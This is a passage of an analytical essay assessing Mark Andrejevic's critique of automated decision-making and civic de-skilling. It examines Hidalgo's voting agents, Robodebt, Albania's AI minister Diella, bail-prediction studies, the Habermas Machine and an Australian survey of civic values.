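The objection is weaker for votes on routine legislation. Almost no citizen discusses 6,000 bills, so an agent that votes on them takes little deliberation away from citizens. But it takes over the work of legislators, who deliberate when they hear witnesses, amend each other's bills and trade concessions. Hidalgo replies that compromise could continue. If 30 per cent supported a bill, 25 per cent rejected it and the rest abstained, its drafters would have to rewrite it until it had enough support. In the talk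 he also imagines an algorithm that writes laws to reach a chosen level of approval. That would produce a kind of compromise, but without anyone having to listen to an opponent. As long as the trials stay non-binding, though, parliament carries on as before and the trials give citizens another subject to debate.

### Social de-skilling

Andrejevic compares social de-skilling with what happened in factories when industrial machines took over physical work, workers lost skills, and control over workplace decisions became more centralized. In the abstract of the book's first chapter, he writes that automated media "seek to offload culture itself" onto artificial intelligence and data-driven sorting. People then find it easier to overlook how much they depend on one another. He finds this ironic because the digital industry had promised creative work as an escape from the factory. He also expects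 control to become concentrated again, this time among those who own the databases and write the algorithms.

Hidalgo draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In his account of automation, people make a tool such as the loom, study how workers use it and then automate the worker. He argues that this increased capacity, because Jacquard's loom could make more complex fabrics than people made by hand. His voting agents would extend this process to democracy.

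The factory comparison explains why a loss of civic skill would matter. Weavers had less power to bargain over wages once they only minded machines and owners no longer needed their skill. Citizens out of practice at arguing about public questions would likewise struggle to hold the owners of automated systems to account. But the comparison gives little evidence that this loss is happening. Civic skill is much harder to measure than skill at a loom, and Andrejevic does not establish how much of it people had before. The symptoms of "civic de-skilling" he cites are political polarization, the growing profile of hate groups and worse conditions for public debate, all of which have other possible causes.

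His most concrete case is Summit Learning, a computer-based teaching programme that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative funded. At one Kansas school, several parents withdrew their children, and 80 per cent of parents expressed concern in a survey. One parent said her daughter wore earmuffs to block out the other students. Students in Brooklyn walked out in protest. These reactions are good evidence that people disliked the programme, but they do not show that students became worse at discussion, and the walkout suggests that some could still organize.

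### Who gains from the claim of neutrality

Andrejevic argues that presenting a decision as technical draws attention away from whoever set its aims. In a passage Matthews quotes, he writes that machines will follow the priorities of "those who own and control the automated infrastructure". In the 2016 interview, he says that people with access to the database and the processing power "get to ask the questions". He doesn't expect cheaper computers to close the gap, because by the time everyone has today's capacity, the owners will have more data and faster machines.

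*Automated Media* applies this to what Andrejevic calls the operational city, which sensors and software help to run. A company that installs its own sensors in a public street can collect data about everyone who passes, and it owns that data and can sell access to it. He calls this "an overlay of privatization" and compares it with the commercialization of the internet. If the council later questions how the company manages traffic, it may depend on the company for the evidence. A city avoids much of this problem if it buys the sensors itself or if its contract gives it ownership of the data.

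Hidalgo wants his voting agents to run on an open protocol, as email does, with each user's data in a personal store and no company in control of the whole system. This would make it harder for one firm to gain control of the vote, but a few large companies handle much of email even though its protocol is open.

Claims of neutrality can also serve particular interests by removing causes from debate. Andrejevic quotes Jeff Brantingham, who helped develop PredPol, as saying that in a sense "crime is just a physical process". If so, police need good forecasts, and there is no need to discuss causes such as wages or housing. That view benefits companies that sell forecasts and anyone who would otherwise have to pay for the housing. Andrejevic also notes that an American federal grant programme that had supported community crime prevention shrank sharply after the attacks of September 2001, and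 that in 2004 the government replaced it with one focused on equipment and training.

Causes can drop out of debate without automation, as another of Andrejevic's examples shows. In 2015 the journalist Amy Goodman asked the US senator Barbara Boxer about the underlying causes of the Islamic State group's rise, including the role of Saudi Arabia, an American ally. Boxer said she would leave root causes to Goodman, because her people were under threat and she was going to act. She was responding to urgency that no algorithm had prompted. To blame automation, Andrejevic would need cases in which officials stopped discussing causes because they had bought a system that predicted events.

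### An invented example

Andrejevic's argument combines three claims that need different support. An analysis of how decision systems work is enough to show that none can be neutral. An investigator who wants to show that a system conceals someone's interests has to find out who set its aims, who gained and what they told the public. Researchers who want to show that civic capacities are declining would have to measure them for years, ideally in places that automated decisions and places that did not. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false. If a public agency openly debated its system's aims, the system still wouldn't be neutral, but the agency would be concealing nothing, and the debate might even improve people's civic skills.

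An invented example shows why neutrality is impossible. Of 10,000 people who claim a benefit, 200 are committing fraud. Software gives each claimant a risk score, and the agency investigates everyone above a threshold. A low threshold flags 1,000 people, 160 of them fraudulent and 840 innocent. A high threshold flags 300 people, 100 of them fraudulent and 200 innocent. The low threshold catches 60 more people committing fraud and wrongly flags 640 more who are innocent.

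The low threshold catches 60 more offenders but wrongly flags 640 more people, so it is better only if catching one offender matters more than about 10.7 times as much as sparing one innocent claimant. Nobody can determine whether it does from the scores or the fraud records.

Putting the question in terms of money doesn't remove the choice. If the agency saves £3,000 for each fraud it catches and spends £150 on each investigation, the low threshold saves another £180,000 and costs another £105,000, leaving the agency £75,000 better off. But this leaves out the harm to claimants. Divided among the 640 extra people wrongly flagged, £75,000 is about £117 each. If a late payment or weeks of worry harm them by more than that on average, the harm outweighs the gain, and an agency with a tight budget has a reason not to count it. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but unless it made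 none, someone would still have to choose between kinds of mistake.

The example does not show that anyone is hiding the choice. A minister might announce the threshold and defend it in parliament, or a contractor might set it and call it optimal.

### People are biased and opaque too

A human caseworker also has a threshold. When she investigates on a hunch, she is weighing the chance of catching an offender against the risk of investigating an innocent claimant, but she probably can't say how much weight she gives each, and a colleague may weigh them differently. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defend algorithms by arguing that human decisions are often too ambiguous for a court to tell whether someone discriminated. With suitable regulation, they argue, people can examine how an algorithm was built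 and see which values its designers traded off. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, also argue that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been obscure. Automation could then give people more to argue about, contrary to what Andrejevic fears.

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that politicians often reach agreement by leaving their aims vague. People who disagree about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set up an emergency loan scheme for businesses without deciding whether it cares more about saving jobs or getting its money back, but to automate the loans it has to specify an objective. Coyle thinks being explicit about objectives might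 eventually be healthy for democracy, but doubts that it will resolve conflicts where people already distrust the institution.

Her main case is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020. Teachers had submitted predicted grades, and the algorithm lowered many thousands of them. It gave most weight to each school's past results, which penalized the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It made an exception for small classes, so affluent private schools escaped this penalty. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. The programmers needed an objective, but the public could not debate it in time, so making a value choice explicit in code is not enough. Coyle and Weller therefore argue that some of the hardest problems lie in holding organizations accountable.

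The case also counts against Andrejevic, because automating the grades started a political argument that the pupils won. After a few days of uproar, the government abandoned the results and awarded the grades that teachers had predicted. Once officials published the algorithm, anyone could see which rule had caused the harm. It would be much harder to trace an injustice through the separate judgments of thousands of teachers.

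Andrejevic's answer to the objection concerns bias. In the 2019 essay he welcomes automated decisions that reduce bias in hiring, lending and sentencing. But he adds that bypassing prejudiced people doesn't change their prejudices, which find their way into the systems people build. He therefore wants to address bias "at the human level". He is right that people's assumptions influence the design, but this is a poor reason to hold back a system that decides more fairly than they do. Such a system immediately helps an applicant whom a prejudiced manager would have rejected, whereas changing the manager's mind may take years. Determining how often algorithms are fairer than people requires measured comparisons.

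In the essay, Andrejevic does not address the argument about explicit objectives. He could reply that publishing a threshold improves public debate only if people still have the skill and opportunity to debate it. His case would then depend on the decline of civic capacities, for which he has the least evidence.

### What he would do instead

Andrejevic asks societies to consider which activities they should shield from automation. He does not want to stop automation, and notes that nobody could search the internet by hand. He argues that decisions about whom to hire, convict, promote, admit or elect are inseparable from the social processes that lead to them.

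In the 2016 interview he also recommends public and non-profit infrastructure. Public broadcasters such as the BBC do not need to make money from their audience's data, and he would like universities to support free academic publishing. He prefers to discuss surveillance in terms of power rather than privacy, because he thinks a focus on privacy leads people to defend themselves individually, while groups that lose power can recognize a shared interest and respond together.

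Public ownership would help expose concealed interests, since voters can usually question a public body more easily than a contractor. It would not protect civic skills by itself, because people could avoid the same debates by using a publicly owned voting agent as by using a private one. Governments also misuse data. In the same interview, Andrejevic says he has "yet to see a purely nonbad regime", which is a reason to limit public systems too.

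Andrejevic gives no rule for choosing which decisions to shield from automation. One rule that would fit his argument is to leave a decision to people if they learn about one another by making it together. Jurors do, and colleagues choosing whom to hire may too. A clerk who sorts 10,000 benefit claims alone learns little of this kind, so the agency could leave the sorting to software. But people would still set the threshold, because officials, claimants and taxpayers would need to hear each other's reasons first.

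## What do deployed systems and experiments show?

No single case tests all of Andrejevic's claims that neutrality is impossible, interests are concealed and civic capacities are declining. Government schemes in Australia and Albania are mostly relevant to concealment. Comparisons of judges with algorithms are relevant to what follows if neutrality is impossible, and experiments with voting and mediation are relevant to civic capacities. Apart from an Australian survey that Andrejevic led, none of this evidence was designed to test his claims, and he did not apply his ideas to it himself.

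### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, traced it to a Department of Human Services proposal that the minister for social services put forward as a budget measure.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but tax records gave a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

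In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full $500 each time. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the calculation uses that average for each fortnight she was on the benefit, her payment falls by half of $850, or $425, to $75. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of $5,525.

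Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who claims all year and earns $300 in every second fortnight should have their payment cut by $75 each time, or $975 in total. Spread evenly, the earnings come to $150 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the payment at all. Refining the averaging would fix neither mistake, because an annual total doesn't record when people earned the money. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the commission explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

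The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. That is roughly $4,300 each. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. People had known from its inception that it was inconsistent with social security law, according to Schneider's (2023) summary of the findings in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Holmes also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its illegality, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel*.

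The main fault was therefore a political decision. Dividing by 26 doesn't require artificial intelligence, and a clerk could have sent out the same false debts by hand. But a clerk working through each file might have phoned an employer or noticed that the student had been out of work. Automation made it easy to skip those checks for about 1,700 people a week. It also made a guess look like an official record, which recipients had to disprove with payslips that could be years old.

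Robodebt supports Andrejevic's claim about concealed interests, because a government that wanted savings presented an unlawful choice as a calculation. The scheme also fits what he calls operationalism, since the average income figure could trigger a demand for money whether or not it matched what a person had earned. But officials did the concealing, and governments have hidden unlawful policies without computers. Finding out how much automation added would require comparing Robodebt with a similar scheme that staff ran by hand.

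Robodebt failed by the standard of the law, which already specified a better calculation, so the case doesn't show that neutrality is impossible. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme had been over for years by then, but it doesn't show that Australians had lost the ability to hold a government to account.

### Albania's AI minister

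Albania's government promised to take corruptible people out of public procurement. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. It would manage and award all government contracts with private companies, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Rama said tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. The avatar's script, quoted in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, describes it as having only "data, knowledge and algorithms" to serve citizens impartially. These promises are a clear example of the belief in automated neutrality that Andrejevic criticizes.

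The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use government services online. AKSHI still controls it. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama, who had promised to take procurement out of human hands, responsible for the system's "establishment and functioning", and so gave him authority over it. A month later, DW reported that the government had disclosed nothing about the training data, the code or human supervision.

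Prosecutors have since accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the director and deputy director, though by August 2026 they had not indicted anyone. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development. An actor has also sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without permission. The government denies this.

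The promised AI system for procurement doesn't exist yet. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for this purpose, and judged the announcement of Diella close to public relations. In June 2026 a procurement agency official listed the planned uses, including drafting technical specifications and evaluating bids, at a meeting described in European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026). On 10 November Rama was still aiming for procurement entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's report of his remarks in Paris. A week later, in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the new system, in which humans would still make the decisions.

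Incorruptible procurement is a good example of what Andrejevic calls a fantasy. Software can't guarantee it, because before any program compares the bids, an official can write a specification that only one firm meets. Brojka warns that software trained on tenders awarded by corrupt officials would keep favouring the same firms and help to legitimize the result.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. The communications professor Artan Fuga told DW that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy, a diversion Andrejevic would expect. But the decree named the responsible politician, and lawyers, journalists and opposition members questioned the arrangement from the start. Albania has not handed the awarding of contracts to a machine, so its experience can't yet show whether doing so would reduce corruption or hide it.

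Less ambitious automation may already have helped. Alfapress credits Diella's online services with removing an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. Rama says the share of tenders without open competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If his figures are right, that drop came before Albania had an AI system to judge bids.

### Judges and algorithms

Neither government showed that its system decided better than competent officials. The best-known comparison of that kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. It concerns bail in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk judges had to consider under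 state law. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race.

Nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have come back to court. The researchers got around this by comparing judges who differ in leniency but receive broadly similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know whether each of those 90 came back to court. They can let the model pick ten of them to jail, then compare the missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80.

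In simulations, using the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Such gains were possible in the simulations while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

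These results don't refute the claim that neutrality is impossible. The model does better at an aim that people chose, and the researchers warn that a judge may care about things the outcome leaves out, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. But if a model could keep thousands of people out of jail without increasing missed hearings, leaving the decision to judges would also harm people, by jailing them unnecessarily.

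Andrejevic could answer that the study compares two ways of predicting which defendants will miss court and ignores why they miss it. Some forget the date or can't get there, and a court could send reminders or pay for transport. That is a good reason to provide such help as well, but it doesn't justify preferring a judge's prediction to a more accurate one.

A simulation also can't show what happens when a real judge receives a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examined this through a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The score came from a simple points system, not a model like the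 one in New York, so the studies don't contradict each other, but they rule out a general assumption that the algorithm is better. Neither study measured what defendants and the public would lose if nobody heard a case in person, which is closer to Andrejevic's concern.

### Predicting citizens and helping them talk

Hidalgo's proposal for software agents that vote has led to experiments, but so far they test only how well models predict people's choices. Gudino and colleagues used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants had chosen between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates. The researchers adapted language models to part of each person's choices and checked the models' predictions against the rest. The models did better than a simple rule that assumes people always support the policies of the candidate closest to their political orientation, which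 means they picked up preferences that cross party lines.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter based on that paper, covers six models. It also reports that adding a model's predictions to answers from a sample of the population gives a better estimate of what the whole population wants. All six models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may well be more accurate.

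Agents can predict a population's overall vote accurately without representing each person in it correctly. Imagine 1,000 citizens, of whom 600 support a policy and 400 oppose it. If their agents get 100 supporters and 100 opponents wrong, the errors cancel out and the total is still 600 to 400. But one citizen in five has an agent that votes against their view. A government that wants to know public opinion could accept this, but a citizen whose agent casts a binding vote might not.

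These experiments support Andrejevic's concession that such agents might predict votes well. They can't test his objection, because the participants made their own choices and nobody gave up political discussion in favour of an agent. A researcher could test it by giving agents to a random half of a group of volunteers and tracking over several years whether that half followed public issues less closely or became worse at explaining an opponent's view.

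An experiment at Google DeepMind is a harder case for Andrejevic, because AI helped people to deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose interpreter Andrejevic cites. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a public question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to select a statement, which the members criticize in writing. It then produces revised versions, and the members choose between them.

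The researchers tested the system on several thousand people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority criticism while still reflecting the majority's position.

Automation doesn't have to replace deliberation. The Habermas Machine predicts people's preferences, as Hidalgo's agents do, but people then see the result and can reject it. They also have to give reasons, which Hidalgo's agents would let them avoid. If Andrejevic claims that automation always removes the occasion for judgment, the Habermas Machine experiment is a counterexample.

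The experiment is weaker evidence that the system preserves civic skills. Participants wrote to the machine instead of talking to one another, and it did the mediating, so nobody had to listen to an angry neighbour or find words the neighbour would accept. People may get better at mediating disputes by doing it, so a group that always leaves mediation to software may not improve. The preference of 56 to 44 is also modest, and it concerns the quality of a text. Someone who agrees with Mouffe that political conflict is permanent could object to the aim itself, since a statement most people can accept may hide a disagreement they ought to have. To learn whether the system improves or weakens deliberation in the long run, researchers would have to take it away from groups that had used it regularly and see how well they deliberate without it.

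### The survey of civic values

On 21 January 2025 Andrejevic reported on a survey he had led with his Monash colleague Zala Volcic, the closest he has come to measuring civic capacities. Essential Research, the polling company that ran the survey, published the details in *Mapping civic disposition, media use and affective polarisation* (2024). The company surveyed 2,046 Australian adults online in November 2024, with quotas for age, gender and location. Eighteen questions, each scored from 1 to 5, gave each person a "civic disposition" score between 18 and 90, and the average was 63.5.

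Almost 60 per cent of people who relied mainly on social media for news were in the bottom half of the scale, according to Monash University's *Monash study maps civic values, media use and affective polarisation*. Of those who relied on non-commercial radio, 67 per cent were in the top half, and their average score was 11 per cent, or about seven points, higher than the social media group's. But only 3 per cent of the sample, about 60 people, relied on non-commercial radio, so the 67 per cent could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

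The score also partly measures what the researchers wanted to relate it to. One question is whether public broadcasters should receive government funding, and another is how far people trust mainstream media. People who get their news from a public broadcaster will probably score well on both, whatever their civic skills. Other questions concern economic inequality, business regulation and public health care, which may help to explain why Labor and Greens voters scored higher. Two questions come closer to deliberation, asking whether people look into political information that challenges them and whether they discuss politics with those who disagree. Even here, the researchers relied on people's own accounts and did not observe them in an argument.

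Even if the score were a perfect measure, the correlation couldn't establish de-skilling, a loss over time, because each person answered the survey only once. Social media may weaken civic values, or people with weaker civic values may prefer social media. Monash University acknowledges that the study can't show which. Education or money could also affect both social media use and civic values, since graduates and financially comfortable people were more likely to score highly. Age doesn't readily explain the result, because adults under 35 were the most likely age group to score highly, even though more than half of them relied mainly on social media for news.

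Other results are hard to explain by automation. Of the people who relied on commercial television, where editors choose the news, 63 per cent scored in the bottom half, slightly worse than those who relied on social media. Most people who relied on online news aggregators, which commonly use algorithms to select stories, scored in the top half. Essential Research also found that 22 per cent of people with high civic scores used social media heavily, compared with 17 per cent of those with low scores. Low scorers were more likely to depend on social media for news, and they used fewer sources overall.

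Andrejevic had earlier cited political polarization as a symptom of civic de-skilling. The survey measured polarization as the gap between a person's trust in their favoured party and their trust in the party they most feared, and found no clear relationship with civic scores. People with low scores did not believe more conspiracy theories, except the one that denies human influence on the climate, but they were more often unsure.
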